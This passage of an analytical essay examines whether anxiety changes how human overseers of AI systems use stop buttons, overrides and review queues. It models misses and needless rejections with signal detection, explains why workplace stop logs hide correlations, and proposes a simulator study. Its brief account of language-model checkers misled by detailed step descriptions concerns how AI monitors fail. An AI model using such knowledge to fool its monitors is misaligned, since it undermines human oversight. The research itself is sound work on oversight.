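Fear of an unfamiliar control should fade quickly when people use it often. Reed and Palumbo measured the anxiety of 12 students four times over a 16-week course, and it fell significantly only in the first four weeks. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Szajna's finding that anxiety was related to performance only early on. New overseers who work through a review queue every day should get used to it within weeks, and an anxiety score from their job application would then predict little about how they handle it. The score would also predict little about how they use an override that is private and that they can undo.

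Fear of other people's judgement may last longer, because practice makes someone more competent but doesn't change how a supervisor reacts to a needless stop. If the supervisor reacts badly, each needless stop could strengthen the fear, and a penalty for such stops would add to it.

After training, anxiety may also affect how well people carry out an action more than which action they choose. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, found that only the level of threat determined which action officers chose to gain control of a suspect. But officers who felt more anxious at the time communicated less well, used less proportionate force and carried out their techniques less skilfully. Likewise, a trained overseer might press the stop button at the right moment, which a log of stops would record as a success,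 but shut down more of the system than the fault requires or forget to warn the people who depend on it.

The effect is most likely to survive in a first real emergency that comes after years without a fault. The overseer's last drill may be long past, and the failure may be of a kind that nobody rehearsed, like the wrong diagnosis that caught out students who had practised only on missed alarms. The consequences are also real for the first time, so the overseer may feel more anxious than in any exercise. Because years without a fault give calm colleagues good reason to stop looking for one, the anxious overseer may be the first to notice the problem but still take the longest to act on it.

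Employers can shorten the quiet period by planting faults at unpredictable times and requiring overseers to respond with a real stop or override. This would keep everyone's practice recent and show which overseers hesitate, so employers wouldn't have to infer it from a questionnaire.

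## How large the effect could be and what study would detect it

Nobody has measured how far anxiety moves an overseer's criterion for intervening, so any estimate of the harm must rely on assumed numbers. Such an estimate can still help compare the effect of an anxious overseer with that of a poor tool, and show how easily a real effect could go unnoticed in an employer's own records.

### Errors in 1,000 outputs

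Suppose that a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs and that 50 of them are faulty. Suppose also that the reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a neutral criterion (c = 0). The calculation uses the simplest signal detection model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses. In this model the evidence of a fault follows a normal curve for sound outputs and another, equally wide, for faulty ones. Solving the earlier formulas for the two rates gives

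share of faulty outputs caught: H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of sound outputs rejected: F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given value. Here H is Φ(0.75), or 0.773, and F is Φ(−0.75), or 0.227. The reviewer misses 50 × 0.227, or about 11 faults, and rejects 950 × 0.227, or about 215 sound outputs.

Assume that an anxious reviewer is equally good at telling the outputs apart but has a criterion 0.2 higher, and that a better display would raise any reviewer's sensitivity to 2.0.

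| Reviewer | d′ | c | Faults missed | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, old display | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 215 |
| Anxious, old display | 1.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 163 |
| Calm, better display | 2.0 | 0 | 8 | 151 |
| Anxious, better display | 2.0 | 0.2 | 11 | 109 |

On the old display, the anxious reviewer misses 3.2 more faults than the calm one (before rounding) but rejects 53 fewer sound outputs. That does more harm overall only if a miss costs more than about 16 needless rejections. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule for the best threshold. With p for the share of faulty outputs, M for the cost of a miss and K for the cost of a needless rejection, it amounts to

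best c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (K/M)]

When 5 per cent of items are faulty, a neutral criterion is best only if missing a fault is 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound item. If it is 14 times as bad, the anxious reviewer's criterion is ideal and the calm reviewer rejects too readily.

The better display reduces both kinds of error, so it helps regardless of how the two are weighted. An anxious reviewer with the better display has slightly fewer misses than a calm reviewer without it, and makes about half as many needless rejections.

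This comparison depends on the sizes chosen for the two changes. A criterion shift of 0.2 is not small. If overseers' criteria have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate with anxiety at 0.30, each standard deviation of anxiety adds 0.15 to the criterion. A reviewer would have to be 1.3 standard deviations above average in anxiety to reach 0.2, and only about one person in eleven is that anxious. The display has to raise sensitivity by 0.4 just to cancel the extra misses this shift causes.

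*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Changing what they were told beforehand, or how the information appeared on screen, significantly affected how well they detected errors. But Sterz and colleagues say that training and showing confidence scores have inconsistent benefits.

A new display can also move the criterion instead of improving sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five language models that checked another AI's recommendations. When the recommendation came with a more detailed account of the steps supposedly taken, the models still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible one rejected 96 per cent of correct recommendations, up from 58 per cent. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced these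 false alarms considerably. People may react differently, but an employer who tests a display only on faulty outputs would miss a rise in false alarms.

### Why workplace records could hide a real correlation

Suppose that, in a group as varied as the general public, anxiety correlates at 0.30 with how often people fail to intervene. An employer would probably find a weaker correlation among its own overseers.

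One reason is range restriction, since a correlation shrinks when the most anxious people avoid or leave the job. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for recovering the correlation in the full population. Turned round to predict the correlation in the restricted group, it becomes

r(restricted) = u × r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

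where u is the standard deviation of anxiety among overseers divided by that of the public. If u is 0.5, then r falls from 0.30 to 0.15/√0.9325, or about 0.155.

The value of 0.5 is a guess, more plausible for specialists than for hospital nurses assigned to oversight. A wrong guess also causes errors when researchers estimate the true correlation from an observed one. A team that observed a correlation of 0.155 and assumed a u of 0.5 would report a true correlation of 0.30, but if u were really 0.8, the true correlation would be 0.19. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes the same danger in research on intelligence tests, where few of the original studies reported how restricted their samples were.

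The formula also assumes that the relation is a straight line and that overseers are selected on anxiety itself. Employers usually select them on something else, such as experience or an interview, which may be only loosely related to anxiety. Pfaffel and colleagues give a second formula for that case. They found that when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone pressed stop, both formulas were less accurate than filling in the missing data statistically.

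The other reason is that overseers seldom use some tools. Suppose they press the stop button twice a year on average, and their true rates (each overseer's average over many years) have a standard deviation of 0.5. Most true rates then fall between one and three. If stops occur independently, chance adds a variance of 2 to the yearly counts, equal to the average. An overseer with a true rate of two will record no stops in about one year in seven, and four or more about as often.

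Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. In *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial on scoring doctors, RAND expresses it as signal variance divided by signal plus noise. For one year of stops that is

0.5² / (0.5² + 2) = 0.25/2.25 ≈ 0.11

Revelle and Condon (2014) explain in *Reliability* that an unreliable measure reduces a correlation to its true value times the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.11 for the logged stops, the correlation of 0.30 between anxiety and overseers' true rates becomes 0.30 × √0.11, or about 0.10, between anxiety and the stops in the log.

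Reliability rises slowly as records get longer. With these assumptions, t years of records have a reliability of t/(t + 8), so an employer would need eight years to reach 0.5. Accident researchers have met the same problem. In *Bus accident record; the return of accident proneness*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2009) examined five samples of British bus drivers and found that drivers' accident counts in one period predicted those in another better where accidents were more frequent. Earlier researchers had seen weak correlations and concluded that drivers had no stable tendency to crash, but their counts had been too low to reveal one. Correlations also rose faster with accident frequency when af Wåhlberg and Dorn counted only crashes that were the driver's fault. An employer should likewise separate needless stops from justified ones, although this leaves even fewer events to count.

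A study needs more people to detect a weaker visible correlation. The usual target is 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5 per cent level, two-sided) if the effect is real. For this target, Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) gives a sample size of 85 people for a correlation of 0.30 and 783 for 0.10. The other sample sizes in the table come from a standard approximation.

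| What researchers study | Visible correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| People as varied as the public, behaviour measured without error | 0.30 | 85 |
| Overseers who vary half as much in anxiety | 0.155 | about 325 |
| People as varied as the public, one year of stops | 0.10 | 783 |
| Overseers who vary half as much, one year of stops | 0.05 | about 2,900 |

Few employers have 2,900 overseers doing the same job. An employer with 100 overseers and a year of logs would most likely find no significant correlation, whether or not anxiety predicted how the overseers used their intervention tools.

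### A study that could settle it

In a simulator, researchers can script faults instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that comes close to what is needed in *Bias in the Loop*. They paid 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The researchers planted the errors, so they could count missed errors and needless corrections separately, and they preregistered their hypotheses.

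People with less favourable attitudes corrected more of the figures, including more of the sound ones. They missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This is the best evidence so far for the distrust argument, although disliking AI is not the same as being anxious about it. The sceptics were more accurate partly because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured people who corrected more. For the reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, lowering the criterion from 0 to −0.2 would slightly raise accuracy at that error rate, but would lower it by about six percentage points if 5 per cent of the figures were wrong.

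Design also made a difference. Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong missed more errors and made fewer needless corrections than the others. A little extra typing seems to have raised their criterion for marking a figure as wrong.

A study of overseers would need several changes.

Participants should be people who already do oversight work or are about to start it, such as nurses whose hospital is introducing AI alerts. Of the 22 experiments in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices. Everyone would receive the same training on the simulator, including practice with its controls.

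Participants would complete the questionnaires at least a week before the training. The researchers would score fear of operating the system separately from fear of its consequences, because their effects could cancel out in a total score. They would also measure self-efficacy, general trait anxiety and experience with similar tools, since any of these might predict behaviour better. Suppose that anxiety correlates at 0.30 with missed faults, self-efficacy at −0.40, and the two with each other at −0.50. Anxiety alone would explain 9 per cent of the variation in missed faults, but only 1.3 per cent beyond what self-efficacy already explained.

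In the task, each participant would oversee 400 simulated outputs, 20 of them faulty. Some of the sound outputs should look odd. Peh and colleagues recommend placing surprising but true statements beside errors, so that people gain nothing by suspecting everything. A supervisor should be able to see each participant's interventions, since embarrassment seems to be a large part of computer anxiety.

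Twenty faults per person should be enough. If people catch 75 per cent on average and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the reliability of their scores is about 0.73, compared with 0.12 for a single fault. A correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.26.

The researchers would randomly assign half the participants a pause that is easy to reverse and the other half a full stop with a slow restart. Even calm people should use the full stop less because of the slow restart, so the main comparison would be between anxious and calm people with the same tool. Participants could also mute the simulator's alerts, and the software would record when they did.

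Participants would receive their normal wage plus a bonus that shrinks with each miss and each needless intervention. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, which made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the sum was small and most people did not expect to win it. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 experiments on decisions made with AI and found that researchers usually set the pay without explaining how they chose it. This study would need to explain its penalties because their relative sizes determine which criterion is best. If a miss reduced the bonus by 19 times as much as a needless pause, a neutral criterion would be ideal for the pause group, and the researchers could tell whether anxious people were too reluctant or calm people too hasty.

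A study of about 800 people could detect an overall correlation of 0.10 between a well-measured score and behaviour. With 400 people per tool, it could also detect a difference of about 0.20 between the correlations for the two tools. Cohen recommends a stricter significance level of 1 per cent for studies that test several hypotheses, and at that level a study of 800 people could detect a correlation of 0.12. At an assumed £25 an hour for three hours, wages would come to £60,000 before bonuses. Researchers should also expect dropouts, since only 39 per cent of the people Beck and colleagues surveyed completed the later task, though staff who take part during working hours should be easier to keep.

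The researchers would register the main tests, including which fear should predict which error, before collecting data. They would calculate each person's sensitivity and criterion, adding half an event to each count so that someone who caught all 20 faults did not receive an infinite score. They would also analyse the first fault separately, because it comes before practice could reduce any fear. That analysis has only one yes-or-no result per person, so a true correlation of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.10, which 800 people are just enough to detect.

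The three answers predict different results.

| Answer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Anxious overseers intervene too little | Fear of operating goes with more misses and fewer needless interventions, especially with the full stop |
| Anxious overseers intervene too much | Fear of consequences goes with fewer misses and more needless interventions, with both tools |
| The job and the tool matter more | Neither fear predicts much with either tool, while the choice of tool changes behaviour substantially |

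The first two could both be right, each about a different fear. If anxious people made more errors of both kinds, lower sensitivity would be the more likely cause, as research on worry and attention suggests. Muted alerts are harder to interpret, because people mute them out of irritation as well as fear. If muting correlated with neither fear, that would be some evidence that alert design matters more.

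A non-significant result is not enough to support the third answer. Cohen cites a review of a psychology journal's 1984 volume that found seven studies in which researchers had treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Those studies typically had only a 25 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 800 people, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.07, so the researchers could reasonably rule out a correlation of 0.10. With 85 people, the interval would run from about −0.21 to 0.21.

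The main weakness of this design is that nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so overseers may hardly feel the fear of causing real damage. Overseers who see 20 faults in an afternoon also don't have time to become complacent. A second session some months later would show whether any effect lasts. Kohn and colleagues note that people's general propensity to trust matters less as they gain experience with a system, and the effect of anxiety might fade in the same way.

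### Choosing overseers by questionnaire

Suppose the study found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between anxiety and reluctance to intervene. An employer might then want to turn away the most anxious fifth of applicants.

The benefit would be small. The remaining applicants would average 0.35 standard deviations below the original group in anxiety. With a correlation of 0.3 and the earlier assumption that criteria have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average criterion would fall by about 0.05. In 1,000 outputs with 50 faults, that would prevent 0.8 misses and add about 15 needless rejections. With a correlation of 0.1, it would prevent about 0.25 misses and add five needless rejections. The better display in the first example prevented more than three misses and also reduced needless rejections.

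The employer would also reject many capable people. If the scores are normally distributed, the most anxious 20% of people would include only slightly more than 20% of the fifth who are most reluctant to intervene.

| Correlation | Rejected applicants who are among the most reluctant fifth | Rejected applicants who are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 67% |

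Applicants for an oversight job can easily fake their answers because they can guess the right response to a statement about feeling apprehensive around computers. If all applicants understated their anxiety equally, their ranking would stay the same, but some will be more honest than others. The employer would then favor anxious people who hide their anxiety over those who admit it. Volunteers in a study have little reason to lie, so the correlation researchers find is probably higher than the one an employer would get from applicants.

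Screening could also exclude some groups unfairly. Women in Havelka and Beasley's sample scored higher than men on general anxiety about computers. If women averaged 0.3 standard deviations higher on an employer's scale, a cut-off that excluded 20 per cent of men would exclude 29 per cent of women. The employer would find that gap hard to justify without evidence that the women who failed did the job worse. Older applicants might fail more often too, even though people over 35 missed fewer errors than younger adults did in the emissions experiment. Severe computer anxiety may overlap with clinical anxiety, so a questionnaire could reveal something about an applicant's health.

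A sample of the work is a better basis for selection. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of this kind, note that work samples are among the more valid predictors of job performance, although estimates vary. They add that people's results on one task only weakly predict their results on another, so a useful test needs many tasks, which makes it expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a similar choice for regulators between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take far more resources. An employer that already trains overseers on a simulator could reduce the cost by scoring the same exercises, including some with correct AI outputs. It could then give more practice to anyone who hesitates or intervenes needlessly.
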